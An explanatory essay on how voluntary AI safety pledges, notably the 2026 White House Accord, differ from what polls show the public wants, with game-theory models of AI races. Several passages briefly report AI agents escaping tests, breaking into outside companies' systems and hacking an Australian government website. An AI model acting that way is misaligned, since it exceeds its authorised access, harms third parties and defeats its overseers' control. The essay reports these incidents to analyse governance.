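# Why voluntary safety pledges by technology firms diverge from what the public wants

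## Voluntary safety pledges and the ways they can depart from public wishes

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads of six American technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). The accord is a voluntary pledge, meaning a public promise that no law requires and that the promiser can withdraw. Technology companies have made many such pledges about AI, and critics argue that the pledges, or the companies' later conduct, fall short of what the people exposed to the risks would want.

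Six executives signed Trump's "Super Intelligence" accord: Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Several other executives, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft, attended the White House meeting but did not sign (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*).

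The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reproduces most of the text, which describes four layers of "controls and audits" for companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems of the day. First, the company monitors its models, during training and after release, for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also monitors their alignment (whether they pursue the aims their developers intend) and ensures that they do not break into computer systems. Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works. Third, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it independently. Fourth, a committee of independent board members receives reports from all three and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

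The wording is weaker than the list suggests. The signatories wrote that "we believe each company should implement" the four layers. Connor Martin, a former deputy director of the US government committee that screens foreign investment, wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that any government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should", because nobody can show such a sentence to be false. It stays true as long as the signatories hold the belief, whatever their companies do. Martin found the word "will" only where the companies undertake to meet regularly and set standards. The closing lines are somewhat firmer than this criticism implies, since the signatories add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". But the Accord contains no consequences for breaches, as MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies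 sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026) notes, and Trump called it "morally binding".

The Accord's deadlines came two months later. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories on 3 December 2026, and that the White House announced the results. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the same date. These deadlines make part of the Accord testable for the first time, because outsiders can find out whether a company has hired an auditor, though it is harder to establish whether the auditor is independent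 or the controls are any good.

### Kinds of pledge

How easily a company can change a safety pledge depends partly on whom it made the pledge to. Some companies publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities they test their AI models for and what they will do if they find any. A company that wrote its framework alone can change it without anyone else's agreement.

In a joint industry pledge, several companies promise the same conduct. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, whose members include hardware makers, cloud providers and social networks, is an older example from outside AI. Its paper *The importance of vulnerability disclosure policies* explains that, in deciding how companies should handle reports of security flaws, members chose to promote a range of good practices rather than a single policy, partly because their businesses had such different experience of the problem.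 A joint pledge has to suit every member, which tends to loosen it. Competition law may also make it harder for rivals to agree on something as consequential as the pace of development. Amodei has asked the US government to waive antitrust restrictions so that AI companies can work together on safety.

Companies also make promises to governments. The Biden administration obtained a set from AI companies in 2023, and Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, found that the new Accord closely resembles it. A government has more ways to press a company than the public does, since it can turn a disappointing promise into a law, but that pressure may not last if the government loses interest or a new administration takes over.

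The Frontier AI Safety Commitments count as promises to governments, though they depend on company frameworks. The UK and South Korean governments announced them on 21 May 2024, the opening day of an AI summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed, including firms from China and the United Arab Emirates, and others had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories promised to publish safety frameworks, set up accountable governance and, in the extreme case, not develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate. That last promise is a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing AI models if the required safeguards are not ready. Its strength depends on what "sufficiently" means, which each company defines in its own framework.

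The 2026 Accord is partly a promise to a government and partly a joint industry pledge, because the companies signed it beside the president and agreed to write standards together. It is narrower than the Seoul commitments in that only American companies signed, and it contains no pause commitment. It is more specific about outside audits, although Eastland (2026) points out in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that several signatories had already promised independent evaluation.

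### Content, performance and weakening over time

A pledge can disappoint the public in several ways, and a company that does well on one count may do badly on another.

The gap in content is the difference between what a pledge promises and what the public wants it to promise. Under the Accord's monitoring clause, for example, a company should watch its models for dangerous abilities, but it does not promise to slow down or stop if those abilities outpace the safeguards. In mid-September 2026 Amodei had argued for slowing the development of new models until safeguards could catch up, and ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed. Two weeks later the Accord did not include the idea, as the psychologist Gary Marcus pointed out in comments quoted in Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. Someone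 who wants a slowdown would remain dissatisfied even if every company monitored its models perfectly. Vague terms make this gap hard to measure. Luiza Jarovsky, a specialist in AI governance, observed that the signatories did not define "alignment" or "robust internal controls". Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, likewise objected that the companies can still set the scope of their own oversight.

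The gap in performance is the difference between what a pledge promises and what the firm does. Under the clause on break-ins, companies should ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Business Standard's *US AI accord* recounts that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed before the signing that their models had reached outside systems during tests. Those incidents did not breach the pledge, because they came before it. A similar incident in 2027 might, but the clause concerns controls meant to prevent break-ins, so a company whose controls were in place and failed could claim to have kept its word. Most outsiders would probably judge it by the result.

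A pledge weakens over time when the companies change it to promise less. The Accord's clause on regular meetings allows this, because the companies will set the standards and best practices at those meetings and can revise them later. If they agreed in 2028 to test for fewer dangers, each could fully meet the new standard while doing less than before. The only change so far, the December deadlines, strengthened the Accord by making it more definite.

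A company that is about to break a promise can weaken it first. It then keeps the weaker promise, but that promise is further from what the public wants. Anyone who counts only broken promises will therefore miss some of the divergence, and may even rank a company that promises little above one that promises much and falls slightly short.

Part of the gap in content between pledges and public wishes is that pledges are not binding. Laws typically carry clear penalties, while the looser arrangements that scholars call soft law are less enforceable, according to a text from the Mercatus Center. No voluntary pledge can satisfy a person who wants a binding rule on audits, because even a company that copied a model law word for word into its safety framework could still withdraw it. Eastland cites a poll in which more than seven in ten US voters preferred candidates who back stricter AI guardrails,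 but those voters may have wanted more safety, legal compulsion, or both. The line between pledges and laws is not perfectly sharp. US regulators can in principle treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice, and the Accord's signatories accept that "it may make sense" to turn its steps into law. A company acting alone can do little about the lack of binding force except support such a law.

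### The affected public

The affected public is everyone who bears the risk of a product, whether or not they are customers, shareholders or citizens of the firm's home country. Eastland mentions a 2026 incident in which AI agents built by OpenAI hacked an Australian government website. Australians who relied on that site had a stake in OpenAI's safety measures even if they had never bought its products, but they had no vote in the company's home country.

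Customers can take their money elsewhere if they lose trust in a company. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, gave this as the main reason to expect companies to keep the Accord, arguing that people will be more comfortable using AI if they trust the product and its maker (WBOI, *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders*, 2026). This is a fair argument about harms that customers suffer or can see. It applies less well to harms that fall on strangers, because bystanders have no business to withdraw and buyers may prefer a cheaper or more capable product whose dangers fall mostly on others. Shareholders receive the profits if a risky product succeeds, but can lose only what they invested if it fails. Customers and shareholders are also members of the affected public, and a large enough disaster would reach them, but they have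 a private gain to set against the risk that many other people do not.

A cost that falls on people outside a decision or transaction is what economists call an externality. Factory smoke is the usual example, and damage to a third party's computers is another. A company has less reason to prevent such a cost because it does not bear it.

A related difficulty arises whenever one party, the agent, acts on behalf of another, the principal, and knows more about the task. A surgeon, for example, is an agent for the patient. When an AI company pledges to protect the public, it offers to act as the public's agent, although the public did not hire it and cannot dismiss it. The company also knows far more than the public does. Mehta noted that people inside these firms often work with models more advanced than any the public has seen.

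An agent in this position may take less care because others cannot observe its efforts or because others bear the loss, a problem called moral hazard. Outsiders learn that a model has broken into a company's systems, but they seldom learn how many weeks of testing the developer skipped beforehand. Outside auditors are a standard remedy because they let the principal see more. Under the Accord, however, each company hires its own auditor and there is no common testing method, so the public must also trust an auditor it did not choose.

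Companies may also face a collective-action problem, in which all members of a group would gain if all acted, but each gains more by leaving the effort to others. Suppose every AI developer would prefer that all of them spend six more months on testing. A developer that waits alone may lose customers and staff to those that do not, and the public is still exposed to the rivals' models. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told Canadian parliamentarians, in testimony published on openparliament.ca, that without rules for everyone, a voluntary code favours the corporations that ignore it, because they have lower costs.

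### Two explanations to test

Competition between firms is one possible cause of the gap. On this account, companies would promise more, and keep more of their promises, if they could be sure that their rivals would too. Martin argues that to slow down, a company must move money, staff and computing power from making its models more capable to making them safer, and that this pays only if an extra dollar spent on safety brings in as much revenue as an extra dollar spent on capability. Anthropic, by the figures Martin cites, had an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.6 billion, so it can hardly afford to lose customers.

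It would count against this explanation if companies with a secure lead kept their pledges no better than companies under pressure, or if pledges weakened when no rival was gaining ground. Company opposition to laws that bound all of them equally would also count against it, but less strongly, because a law in one country leaves foreign rivals free. The Accord left out a slowdown even though the heads of rival companies had just endorsed the idea, but this is weak evidence that competition was the cause. Trump had rejected calls to slow down, saying that the United States must stay ahead of China, and the companies may simply have signed what he would accept.

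The other explanation is that punishment comes rarely and late. A company that skips a safeguard saves money at once. The harm may follow years later or never, and the victims may be unable to trace it to the company. Even a successful lawsuit cannot take more than the company owns, however great the harm, a limit known as limited liability. Even managers who wish to behave well may therefore give the possible penalty little weight against an immediate saving.

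This account would be less plausible if companies facing quick and near-certain penalties broke their promises as often as companies facing none, or if companies kept expensive promises for years with no prospect of a penalty. Mehta thinks many people in the industry genuinely worry about the dangers of AI, and if their convictions determine what companies do, punishment should matter less than this account implies.

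Competition and weak punishment may work together, since a head start over a rival is more tempting when the penalty for taking it is remote. Cases where only one is present can help show which matters more. If competition is the main cause of the gap, we would expect a company with no serious rival to keep its pledges even with nothing to fear from courts or regulators, and companies in a crowded market to neglect theirs even where regulators punish lapses at once. If weak punishment is the main cause, we would expect the company without rivals to neglect its pledges and those in the crowded market to keep theirs.

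## Surveys of what the public wants from AI companies

A simple poll is often a poor guide to what the public wants from AI companies, because it can mix up a wish for safer models with a wish for binding law. A conjoint experiment can separate the two by asking people to choose between packages whose features vary at random, which shows how much each feature affects their choices. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used this method to compare ways of regulating AI.

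### Proposals for regulation in seven countries

In December 2025 the survey company Dynata questioned 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country. People in all seven countries tended to agree that AI requires regulation. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average answer ranged from 4.8 in India to 5.6 in China.

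Each respondent then saw nine pairs of hypothetical proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI". Either government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules, which would apply either nationally or internationally. Respondents picked one proposal from each pair.

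The purpose of a proposal mattered most. Respondents chose a proposal about 12 percentage points more often if it aimed at safety than if it aimed at innovation. They chose proposals from governments only 2.9 points more often than proposals from technology firms, and favored international rules over national ones by about the same margin. These averages include pairs in which both proposals had the same purpose or the same source. Without those pairs, the figures imply that people chose safety over innovation about 61% of the time, and a government's proposal over a firm's only about 52 or 53% of the time.

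On average, these respondents would rather have safety rules from companies than innovation rules from governments. This suggests that many people care more about a rule's purpose than about who wrote it, which favors voluntary pledges more than the companies' critics might expect. But the experiment described the companies' proposals as regulation rather than pledges, and respondents did not learn whether a company could withdraw from its own rules. None of the three domains covered the testing and release of frontier models, the main subject of AI companies' safety pledges.

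The averages also hide large differences between countries. The table shows each feature's advantage in percentage points, and an asterisk marks results that are not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4* |
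| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0* | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 3.0* | 1.6* | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3* | 10.5 | −4.0 |

Brazilians slightly preferred technology firms to government, while Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Across all countries, respondents favoured government in policing and warfare but had no clear preference in the workplace. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people accept private authority more readily where companies are the main operators, or where they think the state is poorly equipped to govern a complex technology.

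The preference for government was fragile in another way. It was three to four points stronger in the second and third sets of questions than in the first, so it must have been close to zero when people began. Perhaps they formed a view as they answered. The preference for safety did not depend significantly on the order of the questions.

Lundgren and Tallberg also compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who had high education, high income and a managerial or professional job, with 6,446 respondents who had none of these. The elite group's preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points weaker, and its preference for government over technology firms was 8.6 points stronger. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, so it needs repeating. The executives who write pledges and the officials who negotiate them mostly belong to the elite group. If they share its views, they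 may promise less safety than other people want, even when competition is mild and punishment is certain. The elite group's stronger preference for government fits this explanation less well, because people who favor public regulation have no obvious reason to settle for voluntary pledges.

### American polls in September and October 2026

In the United States, Quinnipiac University asked 1,202 adults more directly about AI companies from 24 to 27 September 2026. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86% supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. While 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, 47% wanted them to slow down. Forty-five percent had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29%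 had not much, 21% had some and 3% had a lot.

Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that 81% of respondents put safety before innovation and 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China, but that it was unclear how they ranked these two priorities.

A Reuters/Ipsos poll a few days earlier had asked for such a ranking. It questioned 1,277 adults online over four days ending on 20 September. *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, in The Straits Times, reports that 73% thought it more important for the United States to ensure that AI is developed safely and responsibly, while 23% thought it more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) had described a similar split in a Fox News poll from the previous December, in which eight in ten voters favoured careful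 development and two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Most Americans apparently want both safety and a lead, but would choose safety over a lead.

In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of respondents also worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. When asked about a slowdown in AI development, 55% said it would be a good thing and 13% said it would be a bad thing. The remaining third were unsure or did not answer, a large share for a question that had been in the news for days.

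The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, using a panel that recruits its members by random selection. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten said keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about half said promoting innovation should be that high a priority, and slightly fewer said so about competing with China.

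CBS News and the polling company YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September (*Will AI harm humans?*, CBS News, 2026). Respondents wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and thought companies and government shared responsibility for its safety. They also wanted the United States to develop AI faster than China. These wishes are compatible if China also slows down, or if the United States is far enough ahead to slow down without losing its lead. A company acting alone cannot bring about either condition, so no pledge it makes could fully satisfy these respondents.

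All four polls ended before the companies signed the White House Accord on 29 September, so their respondents were not judging it. Reuters and Ipsos ran another poll in the six days after the signing, this time reporting the views of registered voters. It found that 57% thought the Trump administration had not taken the risks of AI seriously enough or at all, and 54% thought the same of Congress (CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*). It also found that 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter government regulation.

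### Whom people would put in charge

The public is much clearer about wanting AI oversight than about who should provide it. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026), a study for the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, draws on a survey of 2,000 American adults from March and April 2025. Respondents rated, on a ten-point scale, how important it was that a responsible entity monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems. 78% answered six or more, and 48% gave the maximum.

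The survey then asked whom respondents would trust most "to manage and operate" such systems. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among those who chose an arrangement, more than half picked either a partnership of several countries or one between government and business. Private firms and the US government each received moderate support. People who thought monitoring especially important were less likely to choose private firms and more likely to choose a multinational partnership.

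Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as expressing no opinion, but it could equally express distrust of everyone on the list, and the survey provides no way to distinguish the two. The question was also about who should run powerful AI, not who should regulate the companies that run it. A person might be happy for a private firm to operate a model and still want the government to inspect it.

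Americans' low trust in AI companies does not mean that they trust the government to handle AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job. According to Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026), 63% of voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a figure that had changed little since 2023. Two-thirds of respondents in CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use. People outside the United States may instead trust technology companies more than government. Lundgren and Tallberg found that trust in the companies was generally higher, especially in India and South Africa.

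Many people want companies and government to share responsibility for AI safety. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 54% of Americans said the government should create rules for companies developing AI, and 53% said the companies should work together on a shared set of rules. Only 16% said each company should be allowed to create its own. In Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026), 54% of voters assigned a great deal of responsibility to the technology industry and 51% to the federal government. By these figures, a safety framework that a company writes alone is less popular than a joint industry standard, which has about as much support as government rules. But Gallup also found that 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety, so support for industry rules does not extend to letting companies judge the safety of their own systems.

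### The demands beside the pledges

*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an AI Policy Institute poll of 1,007 likely voters in June, made respondents choose between policies, and mandatory safety and security standards beat every alternative. Respondents across parties and age groups also widely agreed that companies should build the most powerful systems only if humans can control them and shut them down. These demands can be compared with two pledges, the 2026 Accord and the commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit in 2024.

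| Demand | What respondents wanted | What the pledges promise | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent standards | 86% would require companies to meet them (Quinnipiac University Poll); 72% want independent experts to test AI (Gallup) | The Accord promises outside audits, but the companies write the standards and hire the auditors | Match on outside checks; fall short on standards |
| Pace | 77% want companies to stop or slow down so that someone can evaluate the safety of powerful systems (Quinnipiac University Poll) | The Accord has no promise on pace; the Seoul signatories would hold back a model whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate | Accord silent; Seoul falls short |
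| Human control | About 80% call it a high priority for government (Labow); voters want a shutdown condition (AI Policy Institute) | The Accord covers monitoring of alignment and controls against break-ins, without a condition that stops development | Fall short |
| Government role | Mandatory standards beat every alternative (AI Policy Institute) | The Accord's signatories accept that it "may make sense" to turn its steps into law | Fall short |

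Survey answers and company pledges can be compared only roughly. AP-NORC, for example, asked what the government should prioritise, and a respondent who wants the government to keep AI under human control may have no view on what a company should promise. The Seoul commitments could also satisfy the demand on pace if companies set a strict threshold for unacceptable risk. Someone who wants development to slow down now would still find them too weak, because they restrict a company only when it judges a particular model too risky.

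The pledges come closest to what the public wants on outside testing, which a company can pay for without giving up a planned release. They contain the least about pace, where a promise might lose a company customers. We would expect roughly this pattern if competition shaped the pledges, but also if companies promised whatever required little sacrifice, with or without rivals. The table therefore can't show which explanation is right.

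### How firm the preferences are

Some of these majorities are probably inflated. People tend to agree with proposals in surveys, which researchers call agreement bias, and it is hard to oppose "safety standards" or "guardrails" in the abstract. The 91% in the Quinnipiac poll who thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails may include many who have barely considered the matter. Sargent and colleagues made agreement even easier by asking about oversight by a "responsible entity".

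Questions that force a choice avoid most of this problem, since a respondent cannot agree with both sides. Respondents still chose safety by about three to one in the September Reuters/Ipsos poll. In May, Fox News asked voters whether regulation should give priority to protecting the public interest or promoting innovation, and they chose the public interest by 80% to 19%. The AI Policy Institute's poll also forced a choice, but the institute campaigns for AI regulation and wrote the options, so its results deserve less weight than those of the news organisations. The conjoint experiment found a smaller advantage for safety. Even in the United States, its figures imply that people chose the safety proposal about 65% of the time when the two proposals had different purposes. Part of the difference from the polls may be noise, because 39% of all respondents in the experiment failed a demanding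 attention check. Lundgren and Tallberg found that preferences were, if anything, slightly stronger among those who passed.

A more serious weakness is that almost none of the questions included a trade-off. Quinnipiac's question on independent standards mentioned slower development, but most of the respondents wanted development to slow down anyway, so for them this was a benefit. A harder test would be to ask whether they would accept higher prices, fewer jobs in the industry or a delay in new medical treatments. Support would surely fall, though we can't tell from these polls by how much.

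The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in March, found that Americans were using AI more even as their views of it soured. Someone who badly wants safer AI can still reasonably use a chatbot, because giving it up means losing its help and makes almost no difference to how its developer behaves. The same person might support a rule that slowed every company down. But what people do is some guide to what they would give up for safer AI, so the rise in use could also mean that their worries are shallow.

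AI also matters less to voters than the large majorities suggest. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which AI came last of 13 issues they cared about. The poll was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a politician known for his conflict with the AI industry, so its sponsor had no interest in making AI look unimportant. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), from February and March, found that 27% of adults had heard a great deal about AI, while 22% had heard little or nothing. A preference can be sincere and still have little effect on how people vote, so a company that disappoints these voters may face few consequences, which makes the gap between pledges and public preferences easier to sustain.

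The September polls may also reflect temporary alarm. Over the summer, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped a test and broken into another company's systems, a researcher at Anthropic had resigned over the danger of extinction, and the heads of leading companies had called for a slowdown. Some 69% of respondents in the September Reuters/Ipsos poll had followed the news about the slowdown, and people who hear Amodei ask for one may be more inclined to favour it. If so, the companies' leaders helped create public demand for a slowdown, which they then left out of their later pledge.

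Comparisons with older polls suggest that the effect was small, and that opinion changes over a year or so rather than with each incident. The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63% in February, months before these events, and AP-NORC's figure in September was 64%. The questions differed, as Pew's respondents could say they were not sure, and 16% did. The share of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55% in March and 53% in September. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 62% of voters thought AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind, about the same as in August 2025. The share who saw AI as a negative influence on society rose from 36% to 39% between August and September, which is within the poll's margin of error. The larger change came earlier. Bloomberg Government's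 *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that the 55% in March was 11 points higher than in April 2025.

Opinion on AI also varies unusually little by party. Matt Levendusky of the Annenberg Public Policy Center called the lack of polarisation striking and thought the public was waiting to see what politicians would do. Current preferences could therefore be less stable than they look, because if one party made AI safety its cause, supporters of the other might begin to doubt it.

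The biggest gap in the evidence is the views of the affected public outside the United States. Surveys put nearly all their detailed questions about companies, pace and standards to Americans. Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed people in six other countries, but not in Australia, whose government website OpenAI's agents broke into. Their samples also include few people with little education, particularly in India and South Africa. To correct for this, Dynata gave some respondents in India about 17 times the weight of an average one, so a few people's answers can change the result.

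The pooled result counts each of the seven countries about equally, but China and India, which showed the weakest preference for safety, have far more people than the other five combined. Weighting the countries by population would cut the 12-point advantage for safety by more than half. A pledge that put more emphasis on innovation might therefore disappoint most Americans, Britons and Germans without clearly departing from what most people in the surveyed countries want.

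In the United States, at least, the public's preference for safety over speed seems firm enough that a pledge can diverge from it. Polls by different organisations have found this preference, it holds when respondents are forced to choose, and it has lasted for most of a year. The demand for independent testing also looks solid, though fewer poll questions have covered it. Views on who should write the rules are much weaker, and respondents are so divided that a company could hardly violate their preferences. The polls show support for a slowdown, but nobody asked whether it should last three months or three years, so any real slowdown would satisfy some of the 77% and disappoint others.

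### Whether companies may know better

Even a firm preference may be mistaken. AI companies know far more about their models than poll respondents do. A patient wants to survive an operation but usually leaves the choice of instruments to the surgeon. Only about 3,300 of Lundgren and Tallberg's 14,239 respondents answered three easy questions about AI correctly, one of which asked them to identify Anthropic as an AI developer from a list that included the shipping company Maersk. People who know this little may ask for tests that reveal nothing useful, or for a delay that leaves a model no safer. They may also overlook future benefits, such as medicines that AI might help discover. On this view, a company may serve the public better by departing from the polls.

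The argument for leaving safety decisions to experts is strongest on technical questions. It would be foolish to let a poll decide which dangerous abilities a company should test for, or how. The argument is weaker on how much risk to accept, because an engineer can know how a model works without knowing how much danger other people should bear for faster progress. The people who would be harmed have at least as good a claim to decide that as engineers do.

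If the demand for safety came from ignorance, we would also expect better-informed people to share it less, but the little evidence available does not suggest that they do. Lundgren and Tallberg found that respondents who answered all three questions correctly preferred safety about as strongly as the rest, and preferred government to technology firms more strongly. However, answering three easy questions correctly does not make someone an expert, and experts might have different preferences.

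The companies sometimes agree with the public. Two weeks before the Accord, Amodei and Altman had publicly taken much the same side as most poll respondents on the pace of AI development, and Claims Journal reports that Amodei had promised to slow development of the most advanced models. The companies' superior knowledge can hardly explain why a pledge omits something that its best-informed signatories had called for. It may explain other omissions, but the public cannot see what the companies know and so cannot tell whether those decisions are well-founded or just convenient for the companies.

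## Models of competition between firms that pledge

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help explain why companies might not promise a slowdown even when their leaders favour one. An invented example with two firms shows how a collective-action problem can lead both to break their pledges, and how they can fail the public even without such a problem.

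### Two firms and one safety measure

Suppose two firms have each pledged to take a safety measure. Each earns a yearly profit of 10 before paying for the measure, which costs 3. If only one firm skips it, that firm can release products sooner and takes 4 in profit from its rival. Each firm that skips the measure also causes accidents that cost both firms 2 each, for example through lost trust, and cost the public 8.

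If both firms keep the measure, each earns 10 − 3 = 7. If both skip it, each saves the 3 but loses 2 for each skipped measure, and so earns 10 − 4 = 6. If only one skips, it takes 4 from its rival and earns 10 + 4 − 2 = 12, while the rival earns 10 − 3 − 4 − 2 = 1.

Skipping the safety measure is a dominant strategy, because a firm earns more by skipping whatever its rival does. It earns 12 rather than 7 if the rival keeps the measure, and 6 rather than 1 if the rival skips it. Both firms therefore skip and earn 6 each, although each would earn 7 if both kept the measure. This is a collective-action problem, and the public loses 16 as a result.

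Both firms may keep their pledges if they face the same choice every year. Suppose each keeps the measure until the other skips it, and then skips it forever. A firm that breaks its pledge gains 5 this year and loses 1 in every later year. Let the discount factor, δ, be the value today of one unit of profit a year from now. Keeping the pledge forever is worth 7/(1 − δ), and breaking it is worth 12 + 6δ/(1 − δ), so keeping it is at least as good if δ is 5/6 or more.

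An established firm that discounts next year's profit by a tenth has a discount factor, δ, of 0.9 and passes this test. But δ also has to allow for the chance that the rivalry will end. If there is a 15% chance each year that a third firm takes over the market, the same firm's δ falls to 0.9 × 0.85, or about 0.77, and it breaks its pledge. The result also requires that each firm sees the other's lapse at once. If a lapse stays hidden for two years, δ must be at least 0.91 for the firm to keep its pledge.

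Now suppose each skipped measure costs every firm 1 instead of 2, and leave everything else as it was.

| What the firms do | Profits if each skipped measure costs every firm 2 | Profits if it costs every firm 1 | Loss to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep | 7 each | 7 each | 0 |
| One skips | 12 for the skipper, 1 for the keeper | 13 for the skipper, 2 for the keeper | 8 |
| Both skip | 6 each | 8 each | 16 |

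Both firms now earn more if both skip, so they would agree to skip even if they trusted each other completely or signed an enforceable contract. The obstacle is now an agency problem rather than competition, because the firms' interests differ from the public's. Skipping a measure saves 3 and imposes the same loss on each of the two firms, so firms that coordinate keep the measure only if the loss to each is above 1.5. They don't consider the public's loss of 8.

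Both firms skip the measure in each case, so the two cases look alike from outside. But the firms should react differently to a law that makes the measure compulsory for both. When the loss is 2, the law raises each firm's profit from 6 to 7, so both should welcome it. When the loss is 1, it cuts each firm's profit from 8 to 7, so both should oppose it.

### Races to build powerful AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the enmity between teams.

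A team that cuts safety improves its chance of winning but makes disaster more likely if it wins. When nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(en), or full safety if that is 1 or more. If μ and the enmity e are both 1, the probability of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. With two teams, lowering e to 0.5 reduces the probability to zero.

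Teams can be more dangerous when they know more. In the two-team case with full enmity, the risk rises from one half to two thirds if the teams learn each other's capabilities, because a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that safety's only drawback is a lower chance of winning. A team without rivals would therefore choose full safety, so all the danger in the model comes from rivalry. The model can show how competition might lead teams to neglect safety, but not whether a company without competitors would take enough care.

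Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between safety and speed in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. When more firms split the same resources, they put more emphasis on speed, and disaster becomes more likely. Above a critical number of firms, each keeps racing even though it expects AGI to do it more harm than good. As Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), a disaster would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

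That reasoning could explain why an executive would both warn about AI and spend billions building it. It also gives firms a selfish reason to ask for regulation, as in the version of the two-firm example where the loss is 2. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are also fairly hopeful about pledges. They expect that if one firm can credibly commit to slower and safer development, its competitors will slow down as well.

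Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify how much a single firm can achieve. The paper models three AI developers that divide their computing power among making their systems more capable, making them safer and serving customers. A developer that moves faster has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but adds to the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out all three businesses.

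A developer will accept another month of delay only if it removes enough risk. Under a rule that binds all three developers, the month has to reduce cumulative hazard (risk added up over time) by 0.25 percentage points. A racing developer requires a reduction of 8.3 points, partly because it counts only its own third of the danger it creates. That alone would raise the requirement to 0.75 points, and competition for the prize accounts for the rest. In the two-firm example, the first effect corresponds to the 2 that the rival loses when a firm skips a measure, and the second to the 4 that the firm takes from the rival.

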